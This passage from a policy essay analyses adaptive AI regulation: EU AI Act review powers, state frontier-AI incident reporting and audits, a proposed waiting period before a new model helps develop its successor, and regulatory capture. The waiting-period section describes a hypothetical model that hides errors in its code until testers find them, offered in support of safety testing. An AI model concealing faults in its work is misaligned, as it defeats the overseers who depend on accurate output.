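The AI Board, which represents the member states, can recommend amendments, and the Commission must consider the Board's findings but does not have to follow them. Schrepel complains that the Commission "may" propose changes in response to new technology but does not have to. The Act's wording is "shall, if necessary", which is a little stronger, but the Commission decides what is necessary, so his complaint largely holds.

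Article 7(3) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to remove uses from the high-risk list under the two conditions described earlier. Schrepel is wrong to say that the Commission can only add them.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within an area already listed, such as employment or education. If AI companions turned out to worsen eating disorders in teenagers and no listed area covered them, the Commission would have to propose new legislation to treat them as high-risk.

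Only the Parliament and the Council can loosen the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, but the July 2026 amendment made an exception for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The Commission must now adopt delegated acts by August 2027 that limit particular duties where product safety law already protects people at least as well. This should remove some duplicated paperwork, but the exception doesn't let the Commission drop a duty simply because it turns out to be useless.

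### How much can AI change between reviews?

A year is a long time between reviews of AI rules. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

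An official who decided in October 2025 that AI agents were too unreliable to need special rules would have had a reasonable case, but would have had to redo the analysis thirteen months later.

The AI Act's yearly review could miss a change of this size for almost twelve months if the change came just after a review. Even if the Commission then wrote a delegated act immediately, the Parliament and the Council would have three to six months to object to it, so the correction could take fifteen to eighteen months. A correction that needed new legislation would probably take longer.

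A trigger could bring the review forward. For example, a law on AI agents might require a review within 30 days of any agent completing a quarter of the projects on a test like this one. The score should start a review but not change the rule by itself, because it measures what AI can do, not whether anyone has been harmed. Developers might also train their models to do well on a known test, so officials would need several tests and some secret tasks.

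### What the American state laws can detect

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) that rely mainly on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents California's law as a way to ease an "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control. The law requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform later decisions.

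| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly check | Officials recommend changes to the law's definitions and publish a summary of incidents | The office publishes a report | An independent auditor checks each large developer's compliance |

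In California, the reporting deadline falls to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to KPMG. Illinois sets the same 24-hour deadline for such incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though its main duties on large developers begin only in January 2028. These developers must normally also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois will also let members of the public report incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

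These duties should shorten the detection lag for dangerous models, but they are less likely to expose a harmful rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's list of critical safety incidents in Illinois includes only things that happen to a model or because of one, such as some thefts of model weights, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and deceptive behaviour that makes a catastrophe more likely.

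Suppose a company finds a flaw that lets criminals use its model to write malware, and has a fix ready within a day. It then spends two weeks preparing the transparency report it must file before releasing a modified model. If criminals exploit the flaw in those two weeks, the state may hear about the attack, but nobody has to record that the reporting duty delayed the fix. The incident form could ask when the fix was ready and when users got it. Officials could then see whether such delays were common, and check a sample of the forms in case companies were blaming the law for their own slowness.

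The Illinois audits have the same gap. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must describe every departure from the law and recommend improvements. A company that carefully carried out a useless duty would pass. Auditors could also report which duties uncovered a risk in the past year and which produced only documents, and the state could collect these findings from every audit.

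Incident reports can also fail to reveal rules that are too loose. If a developer lost control of a model but nobody was hurt, the event might fall outside the Illinois definition unless it fitted another category. Such near misses are often the earliest sign that a safeguard is inadequate. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that defining frontier models too broadly burdens fairly harmless models, while defining them too narrowly leaves dangerous ones outside the law. California's yearly review of its definitions is a sensible precaution against both mistakes, although the legislature still has to act on the advice.

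Reporting an incident quickly is not much use if nobody can work out what went wrong. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If a company deletes the logs, investigators may never learn whether it ignored a safety rule or followed one that didn't work. The remedy would be enforcement in the first case and a new rule in the second.

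These three state laws make a poor natural experiment. New York amended its law within months to bring it closer to California's, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The same few companies also operate in all three states. If an Illinois audit makes a company improve its security, Californians benefit too, so comparing the number of incidents in each state would not show whether audits work. Researchers could learn more by comparing the faults found under each procedure. If Illinois auditors discover serious faults that a company left out of its reports to California, California would have a good reason to require audits.

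### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Even a good detection system needs time to work, and AI companies increasingly use their newest models to develop the next ones, so a hidden fault in one model may affect its successor before anyone finds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

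Suppose a new model sometimes hides errors in the code it writes, and testers need 70 days to notice. If the company let the model start work on its successor immediately, the model could write code for 70 days before the testers found the fault. If the company waited 90 days, the testers would find the fault 20 days before that work began. With a 60-day wait, they would find it ten days after the work began, and the company would have only ten days of code to check. Waiting matters most if the fault could lead to irrecoverable loss.

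Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily. In the example, that version would leave the faulty model 56 days to work on its successor. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks they should stop instead of slowing down slightly.

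Longer waits might not slow AI much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much waits would delay superintelligent AI. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, and it is not independent of the first because he works for the AI Futures Project.

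These figures are a strong objection to using the wait to slow AI down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up, and a few months would do little to help legislators. The objection is weaker if the wait is meant for finding faults, because testers would still have two or three months with each new model before it influenced another, even if the whole field reached superintelligence only slightly later.

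Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is not far enough ahead of China to do this alone, so he favours a pause in AI research followed by negotiations for an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A leading company gives up much less by waiting two or three months than it would in a long pause. That makes the short wait easier to adopt, but it may also explain why a leading company proposed it.

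Someone also has to decide which models are strong enough to require a wait. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each insignificant alone. A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, then test that version for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything else. The fingerprint would stop the developer from testing one version and using another. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a particular version early, for example to counter a harmful model already loose.

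The post suggests starting with a ten-day wait and perhaps lengthening it to 90 days, because some faults in more capable models take longer to appear. A regulator could set the length by recording when testers find each serious fault. If testers regularly found serious faults after the wait ended, it would be too short. If they found nothing in the last month of the wait in model after model, the regulator could try shortening it, provided the testers were still looking as hard as before.

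### Do existing institutions adapt well enough?

Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models while the AI Act was still a draft, and commentators disagree about what this shows. Schrepel sees it as proof that regulators can't predict AI and need rules they can change continually. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) argues that it proves European law-making adapts. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warned in 2021 that these duties were missing, and he is partly defending his own work because he helped shape them.

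Changing a draft is much easier than changing a law, so Uuk's better evidence is the code of practice for general-purpose models. Officials can update the code to change what they expect of developers without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft it, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. But signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Uuk accepts that nobody can judge the system until the Commission has used its enforcement powers, which it gained in August 2026.

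In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser think regulators should expect to revise their rules and should gather evidence while a rule is in force. They recall that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. They also reject waiting until the risks are clear, since a decision not to act shapes society too. Their argument supports judging AI governance by how fast it corrects its mistakes, but they don't say which evidence should oblige a regulator to change course, so an official can promise to keep learning and never change anything.

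Other researchers put more weight on coping with mistakes than on correcting them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital whose radiologists still regularly read scans unaided can switch off faulty software the day it finds the fault, while one that has let those skills lapse has to keep using the software or turn patients away until the regulator and the manufacturer fix the fault. Resilience reduces the harm a mistake does each month, so less harm builds up before the mistake is corrected. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe that overwhelms every backup.

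### Capture and scarce expertise

All of these designs need people who understand AI and don't earn their living from the companies they judge, and there are few such people. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Auditors must follow generally accepted standards, and the state bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. But the developer hires the auditor, and an auditor who finds too much may not be hired again. Illinois could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and replacing them every few years, if there were enough auditors.

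Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. Their support doesn't prove capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, because the law may simply be sensible. But large companies can also welcome a rule because they can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals can, and they would then have little reason to tell the state that it was too burdensome. Regulators who rely on the biggest developers for evidence that a rule is too strict may miss harm to smaller ones.

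The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission. Uuk notes that panel members are barred from having ties to AI providers, which protects their independence but excludes many people with recent experience of building frontier models. The field is also small. Of the thirteen people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, while a member of the paper's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. People who make these moves bring knowledge with them, but a regulator may struggle to find a reviewer who has never worked with the people under review.

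More monitoring will not help if nobody has time to read the results. A state that receives 200 incident reports a month and has two people to investigate them will have a long detection lag even if every report arrives within 72 hours. Letting more people trigger a review could make this worse, because well-organised industries would file the most requests and the same few experts would have to answer them.

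States can save some effort by working together. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that they exchange confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. If Congress adopted such standards, one team of specialists could do work that three states now do separately. But a mistake in the federal standard would then affect all three states, and officials would have fewer other standards to compare it with.
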